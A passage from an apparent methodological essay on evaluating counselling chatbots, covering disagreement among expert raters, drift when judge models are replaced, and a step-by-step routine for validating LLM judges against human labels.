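All of these corrections assume the human labels are correct. Li and colleagues report good agreement among their clinicians, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.72 for toxicity to 0.83 for empathy. But they give no alpha for medical advice, the rating that varied so much with the clinicians' experience. Agreement on the other ratings was also easier to reach because the answers differed considerably in quality.

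Psychiatrists agreed far less in a newer study, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three psychiatrists practised using the scales together in a 90-minute session, then rated 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.09 for boundaries and disclaimers to 0.30 for active listening. Ratings differed most for replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts and least for replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

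One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5 on boundaries, and explained in an interview that a high score required the reply to remind the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Another gave only 3s, 4s and 5s, and was satisfied if a reply "doesn't claim to be therapy and suggests professional help".

The two psychiatrists would still have disagreed on a simpler scale. *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (2026) measures how well three experts agree on whether an answer is inadequate (1 or 2) or adequate (3 to 5). If the replies on boundaries were divided this way, the stricter psychiatrist would pass at most 8% of them and the more lenient one would pass them all. A corrected judge would give one result or the other, depending on whose labels the researcher used.

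Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists have incompatible clinical philosophies, which better measurement can't reconcile. The interviews do show different values, but much of the disagreement on boundaries comes from one unwritten rule. Raters could easily agree on whether a reply says it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help, even if they disagreed about how much each matters. The VERA-MH form has specific questions of this kind. The clinicians who used it agreed well on suicide risk, which sharply divided the psychiatrists, although the clinicians' shared training may also have helped.

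The study's account of the stricter psychiatrist is also doubtful. In the methods section, 5 is the best mark on every scale, but in the results, higher marks for severity and likelihood of harm mean more harm. This psychiatrist gave an average severity mark of 4.73, which would make the chatbots' replies almost as harmful as possible if higher marks mean more harm. It seems more likely that the psychiatrist found most replies harmless but thought they needed a disclaimer.

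Researchers can still test a judge when experts disagree, but they need to state which standard they are using. The usual choice is the majority label. In VERA-MH, all three clinicians agreed on 336 of 450 ratings, and nearly all the rest were two against one. But the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", so a majority label can hide a serious objection. An average can also hide one. In *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses*, Badawi, Laskar and colleagues (2026) combined two experts' ratings into one score for each reply, so a 3 may mean two 3s or a 1 and a 5. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting the judge's results separately for unanimous and disputed answers.

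Another possibility is to have the judge predict the share of clinicians who would object to an answer. If three of five clinicians flag it as medical advice, a prediction of 0.6 is better than a confident yes. Researchers can score these predictions with the average squared error,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat r_i - r_i)^2,$$

where $r_i$ is the share of clinicians who flagged answer $i$ and $\hat r_i$ is the judge's prediction. A service can then decide how many objections it will tolerate.

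Validity should cause less disagreement than any of these qualities, and careful readers without clinical training could probably label most answers.

### When the judge changes

Companies regularly withdraw the models that researchers use as judges. For MentalChat16K, *CARE-MH* had to replace GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4.1 and Gemini Pro 1.0 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reports that the newer judges gave lower scores to identical answers, with the largest drops in active listening, empathy and holistic understanding and smaller ones in safety and open-mindedness. Averaging the two judges and all seven metrics gives these scores out of 10 for the models that had no counselling training:

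| Model | Original judges | Newer judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.02 | 2.36 |
| Mistral | 6.32 | 4.45 |
| Mixtral | 6.74 | 4.96 |
| Mixtral-Instruct | 5.55 | 6.52 |
| Vicuna | 7.20 | 5.94 |
| Zephyr | 7.63 | 5.89 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 7.99 | 7.45 |

Six models lost between 0.5 and 1.9 points, but Mixtral-Instruct gained about one point and rose from sixth place to second. Stricter judging alone is unlikely to have caused that. *CARE-MH* mentions that six of 2,000 answers could not be generated because the questions were too long, which suggests that the models had answered the questions again. If so, some of the score changes come from new answers, and we can't tell from the comparison exactly how much stricter the new judges are.

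The therapists' answers on CounselChat are a cleaner test of the judges because the texts are fixed. In *CARE-MH*, GPT-5 gave them an average of 3.10 out of 5 for empathy, while Llama 3.3 gave them 4.56. GPT-5 flagged medical advice in 3% of them and GPT-4.1 in 16%. By contrast, when the project kept MentalBench's original GPT-4o judge and the same answering models, the scores hardly changed.

Using the same version of a judge makes results repeatable but not necessarily correct, and the company that provides the judge may withdraw that version. If researchers store the answers and human labels, they can measure a new judge's errors on the same sample and correct for them. The corrected results from the two judges should then be comparable, even if the raw scores are not.

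### From current practice to a better routine

Cho and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of counselling chatbots. Eighteen used language metrics such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer, or perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text. Thirteen used qualitative assessment, such as scoring with a rubric. None reported independent clinical validation in real care or systematically audited its model for safety with high-risk users.

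The review rates the evaluation metrics of nearly all these studies as low risk, which seems generous, since BLEU can give a low score to excellent advice that uses different words from the reference. The review doesn't count how many studies checked for non-replies or measured a judge's errors. Its search ended in May 2025, so it misses most of the recent work on correcting judges.

A developer who wants to compare specialised models on counselling questions could proceed as follows:

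1. Run each model with its own chat template, or with worked examples if it is a base model. Include the model it was fine-tuned from and a current general-purpose model, and draw several answers to each question.
2. Write down what counts as a valid reply, with rules for refusals, wrong languages and answers to a different question. Have the judge apply this definition before it scores anything else, and record what kind of failure each invalid answer is.
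3. Have two people label a random sample of each model's answers without seeing the model's name or the judge's verdict. If a model has only 100 answers, they should simply read them all.
4. Correct the share of valid answers for the judge's errors, and report it with an interval that includes the uncertainty from the human labels.
5. Score quality and safety for the valid answers, then report a second quality average that gives every invalid answer the lowest mark. For safety, list invalid answers as a separate outcome, since an abstract about surgery is neither a safe reply nor a dangerous one.
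6. Have clinicians label a sample for each safety fault as well, because a judge that recognises non-replies may still miss bad medical advice. Publish their individual labels so that others can see where they disagreed.
7. Fix the judge's exact version, prompt and settings before the comparison starts, and save every answer and verdict. If the judge has to change, run the old and new versions on the same answers while both are available.
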